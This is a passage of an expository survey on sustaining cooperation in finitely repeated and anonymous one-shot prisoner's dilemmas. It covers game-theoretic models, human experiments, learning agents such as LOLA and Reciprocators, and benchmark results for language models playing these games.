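The result can hold even if player 2 knows that player 1 is selfish, as long as player 1 isn't sure that player 2 knows. Player 1 keeps up the imitation, and player 2 acts as though it were fooled because it also benefits. But if it is common knowledge that both agents are selfish, and both know which round is last, backward induction applies in full. Developers who publish their agents' reward functions could therefore make cooperation harder.

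Kreps and colleagues also consider a partner with unusual preferences instead of a fixed rule. Each player sees a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to defecting on a cooperator. In one equilibrium, both cooperate until the last few rounds, but in others there is no lasting cooperation. If everyone knows that one player is selfish, the only equilibrium is constant defection. The selfish player is sure to defect in the last round, so a player that enjoys only mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate in that round either.

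Agent P, which gets a bonus of 1.5 for returning its partner's last move, is closer to the committed tit-for-tat player because it repays a cooperative move even if it expects its partner to defect this time. A few agents like P in a population could therefore lead selfish agents to reciprocate for most of a game, if the selfish agents can't tell which partners are like P. *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013) finds a similar effect with inequity aversion, where a player that doesn't care about fairness cooperates at first to pass for one that does.

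### How people play games of known length

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues on people and found that it predicted their behaviour well. Other experiments gave conflicting results on whether people defect earlier as they gain experience, as they should if they are learning backward induction.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data on 340 subjects from five earlier experiments and ran a new experiment. Its subjects played 20 or 30 games, each with a new random partner. Games lasted four rounds for some subjects and eight for others, and the temptation to defect was either mild or strong.

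With experience, people settled on threshold strategies, in which they cooperated as long as their partner did, up to a certain round, and then defected for the rest of the game. If a partner plans to switch in round seven, the best reply is to switch in round six, so the switch gradually moves earlier. Beginners often went back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As they stopped doing this, their first defection could come later even though their last cooperative move came earlier, which explains why the earlier experiments seemed to conflict.

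Cooperation unravelled slowly. In the eight-round game with the milder temptation, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%, while last-round cooperation fell. When Embrey and colleagues simulated further learning, cooperation continued to decline, but some could survive even after a great deal of experience.

People also cooperated more at the start of longer games. A simple explanation is that they find it hard to reason back through so many rounds, but the experiment points to another. Suppose a player must choose between always defecting and cooperating until its partner defects, and expects its partner to do one or the other. In the running game with H rounds, it should cooperate if the chance of a cooperative partner is at least

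1/(H − 1)

This probability is one in three for four rounds and one in seven for eight. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that made it the same in the four-round game with the mild temptation and the eight-round game with the strong one. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40% and 60% in both games and did not differ significantly. Longer games seem to increase cooperation mainly by making it more valuable relative to its risk.

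### Preferences that survive a known ending

Agents with a reciprocity preference may cooperate through the last round even when they have no uncertainty about each other. Rabin (1997) shows in *Fairness in Repeated Games* that cooperation in every round of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be a fairness equilibrium as long as the payoffs in each round are small, however large their total.

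Agent P illustrates why the size of each round matters. Suppose two copies of P can exchange favours either in one round, where cooperating lowers each agent's own payoff by 100, or in 100 rounds, where cooperating lowers it by 1 each time. With a bonus of 1.5 per round, they defect in the single large round but can cooperate in all 100 small ones. Dividing up the exchange makes no difference for two selfish agents that know the number of rounds.

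A designer using a kindness function must also decide whether the agent judges kindness round by round or over the whole game. Rabin's 1993 formula divides by the range of what a player could have given, and over a whole game this range grows with the number of rounds. A single defection at the end would then hardly change the agent's kindness, but would still earn the agent just as much payoff. The agent would be more likely to cooperate in the last round if it judged that round separately.

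Rabin also proves that if the total payoffs are large enough, players can't settle on an outcome, repeated in every round, that leaves one of them with less than it could guarantee itself. In a single low-stakes game of chicken, two drivers with Rabin's preferences may both keep going and crash. They can't settle on crashing in every round of a long enough game, because either could guarantee itself more by swerving. Players can still settle on constant mutual defection in the running example, since it gives each of them exactly what it can guarantee itself.

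Preferences and strategy can also work together. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, study a two-round prisoner's dilemma in which people find cooperating more attractive the more likely their partner is to cooperate, though the strength of this preference varies from person to person. In one distribution that fits the model, a quarter of people always prefer to cooperate, a quarter always prefer to defect, and the rest cooperate if their partner is likely enough to do so. In a single round, half of all people cooperate.

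With two rounds, people cooperate more in the first than in the second, because cooperating early persuades their partners that they are likely to cooperate again. Andreoni and Samuelson's model predicts that total earnings are highest when the stakes in the second round are one and a half to two times those in the first, and an experiment confirmed that it is best to start small. A small first round helps because it lets people learn about each other at little risk. This differs from the benefit of small stakes that Rabin describes, since Andreoni and Samuelson assume that multiplying all the payoffs in a single game leaves people's choices unchanged.

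### The Reciprocator's last round

A built-in reward for reciprocating doesn't always persist when the interaction has a known end. Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators get an intrinsic reward equal to their influence balance multiplied by the influence of their current move. The analysis below derives what they should do in a last round from this formula, and is not an experimental result.

In the last round, a move affects only the immediate payoffs. Cooperating gives the partner 2 more than defecting does, so its influence is 2 higher, whatever the baseline. If the balance is B and the weight on the reciprocal reward is w, cooperating instead of defecting changes the agent's total reward by

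2wB − 1

With a weight of 1, the agent should cooperate if the balance B is at least 1/2. In the earlier three-round example, the agent ended with a balance of 2, so it would repay the favour even if the next round were the last.

But after steady mutual cooperation the balance is about zero, so the agent has nothing to reciprocate and gains 1 by defecting, just as S does. The table compares the Reciprocator with P and with an agent that receives the game's payoff but loses 5 whenever it defects on a cooperator, the penalty Tennant and colleagues use.

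| Agent | Gain from cooperating in the last round, after steady mutual cooperation | Last move |
|---|---|---|
| S | −1 | Defects |
| P | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | Cooperates |
| Agent with the penalty of 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Cooperates |
| Reciprocator, weight 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Defects |

P and the agent with the penalty respond to the partner's last move, while the Reciprocator responds to whatever it has not yet reciprocated. A designer who wants cooperation to last until the end would have to reward the agent for continuing a good relationship as well as for reciprocating what the partner has already done.

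In the second-to-last round, the Reciprocator still has an incentive to defect first and build up a debt. Suppose that the balance is zero, the weight is 1, both baseline cooperation rates are one half, and the partner will cooperate in both remaining rounds. Counting only immediate payoffs, the Reciprocator gets a total reward of 7 if it defects and then cooperates, 5 if it cooperates and then defects, and 4 if it cooperates twice.

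A higher weight makes the last move sensitive to small errors. With Zhou and colleagues' weight of 5, the threshold for cooperating falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the balance is even but the agent's estimate is off by slightly more than 0.1 in the partner's favour, the agent cooperates instead of defecting.

The experiments were not designed to test this. In Coins, the networks that estimate future rewards and influence received the time remaining as input, but the policy network, which chooses moves, did not. An agent that can't tell when the game will end is less able to treat the last round differently.

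### When the partner stops learning

Opponent shaping works by influencing how the partner learns, so it can lose its purpose even when many rounds are left. When the partner stops learning, the partner's step size η in the LOLA update is zero, and LOLA should become a naive learner. It still has a reason to cooperate with a partner fixed on tit-for-tat if δ is above 1/2, but it will learn to defect against a fixed unconditional cooperator.

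A partner that learns slowly can have a similar effect to a short interaction, because the expected change in its next step may be too small to outweigh the immediate gain from defecting.

M-FOS optimizes over a longer horizon, but after the last game in a series, the partner makes no more learning updates for the agent to influence. In that game, the agent benefits from reciprocating only if the partner can respond before the game ends.

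An agent can keep following a policy after the reason it learned that policy no longer applies. Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents remembered only the previous round, so they couldn't tell how many rounds were left. If such an agent has learned tit-for-tat and its training stops, it will return cooperation even in the last round. This reciprocity is a habit left over from training, so it doesn't show that the agent values reciprocating.

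The Reciprocator's extra reward for repaying a favour arrives within the same game, so the agent doesn't have to wait for its partner's next learning step. It can therefore keep reciprocating with a partner that has stopped learning, even when this no longer changes how the partner behaves.

### How far ahead the agent plans

An agent needs to look only one round ahead to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player, provided it understands that its partner will respond to what it does. Over the current round and the next, cooperating and then defecting gives it 2 + 3δ, while defecting twice gives it 3 + δ, so it should cooperate now if δ is at least 1/2. When the next round comes, it plans again and makes the same choice.

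Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found language models that lacked this understanding. They tested five small open models in prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two were instruction-tuned models. In the third round of a 30-round game, one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, let p be the chance that its partner would cooperate. It calculated an expected payoff of 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, and chose to defect. The arithmetic is right for a single round, but it treats p as fixed even though the partner's later moves depend on the model's own.

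The researchers then added a reminder that maximising the payoff in a single round may not lead to the highest total. Qwen3-8B already cooperated more with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, and the reminder widened the gap from 53 to 80 percentage points. This suggests that the model could reciprocate but often didn't take later rounds into account. The reminder made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model that cooperated slightly more with extortionate opponents with or without it.

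Jung and colleagues also tested what happens when some players are committed to cooperating. In each group of five copies of the same model, every pair played a ten-round game, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The agents saw anonymous records of earlier games but couldn't recognise previous partners. In some groups, two of the five were "resilient cooperators", whose prompt told them to cooperate by default, forgive after brief retaliation, and not defect just because the game was about to end. The table shows how much the other agents' behaviour differed from that in groups without resilient cooperators.

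| Model | Type | First defection, in rounds | Cooperation rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 1.34 later | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.46 later | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 0.03 later | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | No change | −11.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | 2.86 earlier | −8.9 |

The results for Qwen and DeepSeek fit Kreps and colleagues' model, in which a better chance of meeting a committed reciprocator makes cooperation more worthwhile. But the language models often switched back and forth or defected early, instead of cooperating up to a threshold as experienced people do, so it is doubtful that they reasoned back from the last round.

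The resilient cooperators first defected 1.0 to 6.5 rounds earlier in these mixed groups than in groups made up entirely of resilient cooperators. Some of these earlier defections may have been the brief retaliation that their prompt allowed, so the agents hadn't necessarily abandoned their instructions.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) separates the effect of planning from that of game length more cleanly. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played at least 200 rounds, after which each round had a 0.75 probability of being followed by another. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator −5. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in this game if the probability of another round, δ, is at least 0.4, so the expected future was long enough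 to sustain cooperation throughout.

Kang compared three ways of choosing a move. The basic agent chose directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. The myopic agent predicted its partner's next move and then chose its own. The planner inferred which strategy its partner was following, simulated how the game would continue, and chose the strategy that did best. In the prompt, Kang described to all three a cooperative strategy that punishes defection for three rounds, and told them to expect their partner to follow it.

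Over 20 games, the planners followed the cooperative path in 99.5% of rounds 190 to 200. The basic and myopic agents never did, and always played an equilibrium of the single-round game, which here means mutual defection. In a harder version, where the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the planners followed the cooperative path 72.7% of the time, compared with 15% for the myopic agents and 0% for the basic ones.

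This is strong evidence that planning matters, because the model and the game were the same in all three cases. But since the prompt described the cooperative strategy and encouraged the agents to expect it, the experiment tests whether they can reciprocate, not whether they would discover reciprocity themselves. Kang also proves that, under certain assumptions, these planners eventually come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, while myopic agents approach an equilibrium of the single round. These guarantees concern the long run, so a designer can't use them to predict how either agent will behave in the first ten rounds with a new partner.

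## Anonymous one-shot encounters

In an anonymous one-shot encounter, a selfish agent has no future gain to protect and no record of its partner to respond to. It also can't influence what its partner learns.

### Why opponent shaping fails

Suppose both players in the running game move at once, the agent cooperating with probability x and its partner with probability y. Their expected payoffs are

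V₁ = 1 − x + 2y

V₂ = 1 − y + 2x

Neither formula has a term that multiplies x by y. The agent's cooperation gives the partner 2x regardless of what the partner does. The partner's payoff falls by 1 for each unit increase in y, whatever the value of x.

The factor in LOLA's extra term for the agent's effect on its partner's learning, ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂, is therefore zero. Only the naive update is left, so LOLA learns to defect. Neural network policies don't change this, because θ₁ still affects only x and θ₂ only y. Looking further ahead doesn't help either, because a partner that follows the gradient of its own payoff moves towards defection at every step, and the agent can't alter those steps.

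The later methods have the same problem. A LOQA agent models its partner as favouring moves with high action values, but here cooperating is worth 2x to the partner and defecting is worth 1 + 2x. The gap is always 1, so the modelled probability that the partner cooperates is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, whatever the agent does. The extra term in Advantage Alignment is a sum over earlier rounds, so it is zero in a one-shot encounter.

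Other prisoner's dilemmas can have a joint term. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner's slope is −1 − x, so LOLA's correction is nonzero, but it pushes the agent further towards defection because the partner gains more from defecting when the agent cooperates. In some other dilemmas the correction favours cooperation, but it can only slow the partner's move towards defection, since defecting is still the partner's better choice whatever the agent does.

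### When players can read each other's policies

The argument changes if the agent can predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Suppose it cooperates with probability p if it predicts cooperation and with probability q if it predicts defection. The partner's payoff is now

V₂ = 1 − y + 2[q + (p − q)y]

and its slope is −1 + 2(p − q). This is the slope from the stripped-down repeated game with δ set to 1, because the agent's response comes in the same round and not the next. The partner gains by cooperating if p − q is above one half, and LOLA again has a reason to raise p and lower q.

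If both players predict each other, the predictions could go on forever. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an agent that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise simulating its partner and copying the result. When two such agents meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, so both players cooperate. Against a partner that always defects, the agent nearly always defects.

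In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) tested whether learners could find policies like this themselves. Each agent could learn how often to predict its partner and how to respond, but had to act without predicting at least one time in a thousand. In his prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 10 and raises the other's by 30, so LOLA's correction would again be zero without predictions. Pairs of learners played 1,000 single games and updated their policies after each one.

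The results depended on η, the learning rate that each LOLA agent assumed its partner had. The true rate was 1. When η was far below that, the agents behaved like naive learners and always defected. When η was about 3, mutual cooperation was almost guaranteed. Higher values made other outcomes more likely, though mutual cooperation remained the most common.

The table shows average payoffs when both agents assumed the same rate. It includes a game of chicken, where swerving counts as cooperating. Mutual cooperation yields 30 in both games, while mutual defection yields 10 in the dilemma and −30 in chicken.

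| Assumed learning rate | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 29.0 | 19.9 |
| 30 | 23.9 | 19.7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that assumed a rate of 3 had no advantage over one that assumed 1, so designers have little reason to compete by raising the assumed rate. In chicken, the agent that assumed 3 averaged 33.0 while its partner averaged 9.8, because an agent in that game can gain by committing to going straight and leaving its partner to swerve. When Hutter used a first-order approximation, as the original LOLA does, agents with high assumed rates wrongly expected their defection to make the other agent give way.

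Naive learners could not sustain cooperation even when they started out similar to Oesterheld's agent, and it began to break down after a few hundred steps. Against a partner that nearly always copies the predicted move, a naive learner does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, so it gradually stops responding to its partner, which then has less reason to cooperate.

A selfish agent can learn to reciprocate in a single game, but only if it can see its partner's policy and has some assurance that the partner will follow it, which is far more than strangers usually reveal. These agents also trained against each other for 1,000 games, and only their final policies would be useful in a true one-shot encounter.

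### The first move of an agent with a built-in preference

An agent rewarded for reciprocating has nothing to respond to on its first move. A Reciprocator's influence balance with a new partner is zero, so its extra reward is zero whichever move it makes, however large the reward's weight. The agent therefore gains 1 by defecting. The agent with Tennant and colleagues' penalty also defects, because there is no earlier cooperation to betray.

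Agent P has to guess what its partner will do. Suppose it gets its bonus of 1.5 for matching its partner's action in the same round, and assigns probability r to the partner cooperating. Its expected bonus is 1.5r if it cooperates and 1.5(1 − r) if it defects. Cooperating also lowers its material payoff by 1, so it cooperates only if r is at least 5/6.

If every encounter lasts one round and both players move at once, the opening move is the agent's whole policy. A designer who adds tit-for-tat's rule of opening with cooperation therefore makes the agent an unconditional cooperator.

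The designer could instead let a Reciprocator carry its balance over from one stranger to the next. The agent would then respond to each stranger according to what earlier ones had done. A defector that met the agent after a run of cooperators would receive the favours owed to those cooperators.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's utility function can support cooperation on the first move, because the agent responds to what it expects its partner to do. If it expects the partner to cooperate with probability p, the partner's perceived kindness in the simultaneous game is 2p − 1. The agent's own kindness is 1 if it cooperates and −1 if it defects. With a weight of Y on reciprocity, it cooperates if

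2Y(2p − 1) ≥ 1

When Y is 1, p must be at least 3/4. When p is one half or less, the agent defects however large Y is.

### How doubt about others spreads

In *Reciprocity with Uncertainty About Others*, Sohn and Wu (2021) examine what happens to this condition when players don't know how much others care about reciprocity. They compare the most cooperative equilibrium among "acquaintances", who know each other's Y, with the one among "strangers", who know only how Y varies in the population.

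One of the paper's examples uses the running game's payoffs and values of Y spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.95. Two acquaintances can cooperate if both have a Y of at least 0.5. 90% of players do, so 81% of pairs cooperate.

Strangers never cooperate, even though the population is the same. Each player knows that the 10% with a Y below 0.5 will defect, so p is at most 0.9. By the condition above, only players with a Y of at least 0.625 will then cooperate, which rules out 35% of the population. That lowers p to at most 0.65, so a player needs a Y of at least 1.67 to cooperate, which nobody has.

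The same condition shows how common reciprocators have to be among selfish agents. If a share f of the population has a given Y and the rest are selfish, reciprocators can cooperate with strangers only if f is at least

1/2 + 1/(4Y)

The threshold is 75% when Y is 1 and 62.5% when Y is 2, and it stays above one half however strong the preference is. Even above the threshold, mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

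Knowing more about others doesn't increase cooperation in every dilemma. Sohn and Wu prove that acquaintances cooperate at least as often as strangers when the temptation to defect on a cooperator is modest, as it is in the running game. But with payoffs of 9.9, 5, 0.1 and 0 and a wider spread of Y, they find that both players cooperate in 64% of pairs of acquaintances and about 67% of pairs of strangers. In that game, cooperating helps a defector more than it helps a cooperator. Cooperating with a stranger who may defect is therefore kinder than cooperating with a partner who is sure to cooperate, and this strengthens the player's motive to cooperate.

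*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation is similarly fragile in a model of altruism. Players' beliefs about each other can sustain cooperation even when opponents are, on average, only weakly altruistic. But a player that is worried enough about being wrong will defect, even if its belief is correct and would otherwise have led it to cooperate.

### When the partner moves first

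A second mover can respond to what its partner has done. Agent P and the agent with the penalty both return a stranger's cooperation.

A Reciprocator may not return a stranger's cooperation. Suppose its designer counts the two moves as separate steps and, since the agent has no record of this partner, sets the baseline from how often first movers in general cooperate. If that rate is x, the partner's cooperation has an influence of 2 − 2x. Returning it raises the reciprocal reward by 4w(1 − x), where w is the reward's weight, and lowers the material payoff by 1. With w at 1, the agent returns a stranger's cooperation only if at most three quarters of first movers cooperate. Above that rate, cooperation is so close to the baseline that the added reward is smaller than the lost payoff.

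Uncertainty can help when the moves are sequential. A second mover with Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's utility always repays cooperation if Y is at least 1, provided that the first mover knows its preference. Sohn and Wu show that if the first mover knows only that a share f of second movers are reciprocal, the threshold falls to

1/(2 − f)

A first mover that cooperates risks meeting a selfish partner, so its cooperation is more generous and gives a reciprocal partner more reason to cooperate in return.

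Suppose 60% of second movers are reciprocal (f = 0.6), each with a Y of 0.8. Among strangers, the threshold for Y is about 0.71, so reciprocal second movers always reciprocate cooperation. Even a selfish first mover then cooperates, because it expects a payoff of 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore occurs in 60% of pairs. Among acquaintances, it occurs in only 45%, because reciprocal second movers reciprocate only 75% of the time and first movers don't cooperate with partners they know to be selfish. But if most first movers and most second movers are selfish, strangers don't cooperate at all.

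### An experiment with people

Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, tested Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory with 66 pairs of students who played a sequential prisoner's dilemma once. First and second movers sat in different rooms, and the procedure was double-blind. Mutual cooperation paid each player 6 euros, and mutual defection paid each 2. If only one player defected, the defector got 8 euros and the cooperator got nothing. Cooperating therefore cost a player 2 euros and gave the other player 6 more.

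Twenty-seven of the 66 first movers (41%) cooperated, and ten of their partners (37%) cooperated in return. The other 39 first movers defected, and none of their partners cooperated.

Altruism can't easily explain this, because a second mover gives up 2 to provide 6 no matter what the first mover did. Inequity aversion can explain it, though, because it leads to the same choices as reciprocity in this game.

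Dhaene and Bouckaert also paid the students for accurate guesses about what others would do and believe. First movers predicted on average that 28% of second movers would repay cooperation, and second movers guessed that this average was 30%. Both figures were reasonably close to the true 37%. The researchers checked whether each choice maximised either the player's material payoff or the reciprocity term in the theory, given that player's beliefs. About 79% of first movers made choices that met this test. Most of the others cooperated even though they expected to lose by it and didn't expect kindness in return.

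All the second movers passed, but they could have failed only when the first mover had defected. After a first mover cooperates, defecting maximises the material payoff and cooperating maximises the reciprocity term, so either reply fits the theory.

People were less willing to punish strangers. In a second experiment, one student could propose either 5 euros each or 7 for themselves and 3 for the other, and both got nothing if the offer was rejected. Only 4 of the 44 students (9%) who received the unequal offer rejected it, although proposers had predicted on average that 34% would. The journal version, *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* (2010), describes beliefs as unbiased in the prisoner's dilemma but biased in this game.

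The 37% is based on ten people, but it is much higher than the 6% of strategies that Reuben and Suetens classified as strong reciprocity. Some people seem to repay a stranger even when they have nothing to gain by it. Because of them, cooperating earned a first mover in this experiment 2.22 euros on average, compared with 2 for defecting.

### Language models told to maximise their own points

*CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, covers single games and several ways of changing them to make cooperation possible. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model played in every combination with the others and made more than 8,500 decisions.

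Besides the running game, the models played the traveler's dilemma, a trust game, and a three-player public goods game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars, and the one with the lower price gains 2 dollars at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the return.

The newer models' near-total defection in single games did not depend on whether they reasoned first. The exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then compared four mechanisms:

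- **Repetition.** The same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's recent record. In a fuller version they also saw the records of the partner's past partners.
- **Mediation.** Players could let a mediator with a publicly known plan choose their move.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

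Mediators and contracts don't require players to have met before or to meet again. In the running game, a mediator could cooperate when both players delegate to it and defect when only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it yields 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates. A contract could require a player that defects on a cooperator to pay the cooperator 1.5. Defecting on a cooperator would then yield 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector would yield 1.5 instead of 0, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player did.

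The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows average payoffs across the four games, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. The last column shows the result of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Setting | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
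| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made outcomes in single games slightly worse because it eliminated the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that cooperated poorly, and cooperation became almost complete. The simulation only changed how common the six models were, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained new models to exploit the survivors.

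Reputation did worst of the four, although it too can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. The fuller records made the results worse, even though in theory they should help by letting a player distinguish a defector from somebody who was punishing one. The models also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. They did punish bad reputations, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

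The models were told to maximise their own points, so defecting in a single game was the right answer. *CoopEval* therefore tests strategic reciprocity rather than what the models would value without that instruction.

Weaker models may not follow such an instruction well. Gao and Raffo (2026) gave a similar one to five small open models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, whether it had a fixed partner or was told that its partner kept changing. In the human data they used for comparison, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones.

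### Models without that instruction

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. The example prompt gives the rules, payoffs and history but no goal. The cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. The last round is the closest to a one-shot encounter because the partner cannot respond to it, but the models still knew how their partner had behaved.

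Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. In these respects Gemini 3 Pro resembles S, the selfish agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks more like P.

The 56.9% may understate how consistently Claude reciprocated. The newest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and even a perfect reciprocator would not cooperate with those in the last round. Over whole games, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected.

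Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that Claude may not have reasoned backward from the end of the game. The strongest models also played only one trial against each strategy. A cleaner test would have models play single games with strangers, with some models moving second, and would give them no goal.

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

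### Punishment that spreads among strangers

Selfish agents that never recognise a partner can still cooperate if they stay in the same population. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed this in 1992 with a contagious form of punishment. Each player cooperates until somebody defects against it, and then defects against everyone. A defection spreads from partner to partner until it comes back to the player that started it.

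Suppose four players pair up at random in each round of the running game. A player that defects first gets 3. Two players are now defecting. In the next round they meet each other with probability 1/3, and the defection spreads no further. Otherwise each meets a cooperator and gets 3, and after that all four defect for good. If W is the first defector's expected payoff from the second round on, then

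W = ⅓(1 + δW) + ⅔[3 + δ/(1 − δ)]

Constant cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ), which is at least the 3 + δW from defecting when the discount factor δ is about 0.69 or higher. Two players who always met each other would need a δ of only 0.5. Punishment takes longer to reach a defector in a larger population, so players have to be more patient.

The threat also has to be credible. A player that has suffered a defection could still cooperate, to slow the spread of defection and benefit from others' cooperation for longer. With four players, this would lower its payoff by 1 now and raise its later payoff by less than 0.5, so it prefers to defect.

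In Kandori's version, a single mistake eventually destroys cooperation for everybody. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that cooperation sustained by contagious punishment can survive a small amount of noise, even if players aren't extremely patient. But the punishment still harms innocent players, and it can't deter an agent that defects once and leaves the population.

### Gossip

Gossip lets players direct punishment at the defector. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested gossip on eight language models in a donation game, where one player in each pair decides whether to help the other at a loss to itself. Donors and recipients switched roles every round and never met the same partner twice. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff.

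In the version with gossip, the recipient sends everyone a message about what the donor did, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation in an endless game if the discount factor is at least the donor's loss divided by the recipient's gain, which is one half in the running game. A donor that refuses to help saves 1 now but may lose 2 in the next round, when it needs help itself.

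They also claim that without public information, selfish agents in the endless game can only defect. This is too strong as a general rule, because contagious punishment needs no public information. The claim is more plausible in a population so large that the effects of a defection never reach the original defector. The table shows how often their agents cooperated in the endless game.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
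|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The lower figures in the last column are imprecise because each model had only five runs. The reasoning models behaved much as the theory predicts for selfish agents. When the game had a known end, they mostly defected even with gossip, while some chat models kept cooperating. The reasoning models also cooperated less when the discount factor was lower.

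These results are far better than those for reputation in *CoopEval*, but the studies differ in several ways. Zhu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, while *CoopEval* used a continuation probability of 0.8. Zhu's agents also received judgements along with a record of moves, which may have helped them agree on what counted as bad behaviour. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and gave the agents no shared convention for their meaning, cooperation dropped sharply.

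Agents can lie when they gossip, so the researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept defecting.

The system depends on agents keeping the same name. If a defector could return under a new name, the warnings about it would no longer apply. The other agents would have to either trust newcomers, which would let the defector exploit them repeatedly, or refuse to help any agent without a record, which would also shut out honest newcomers.
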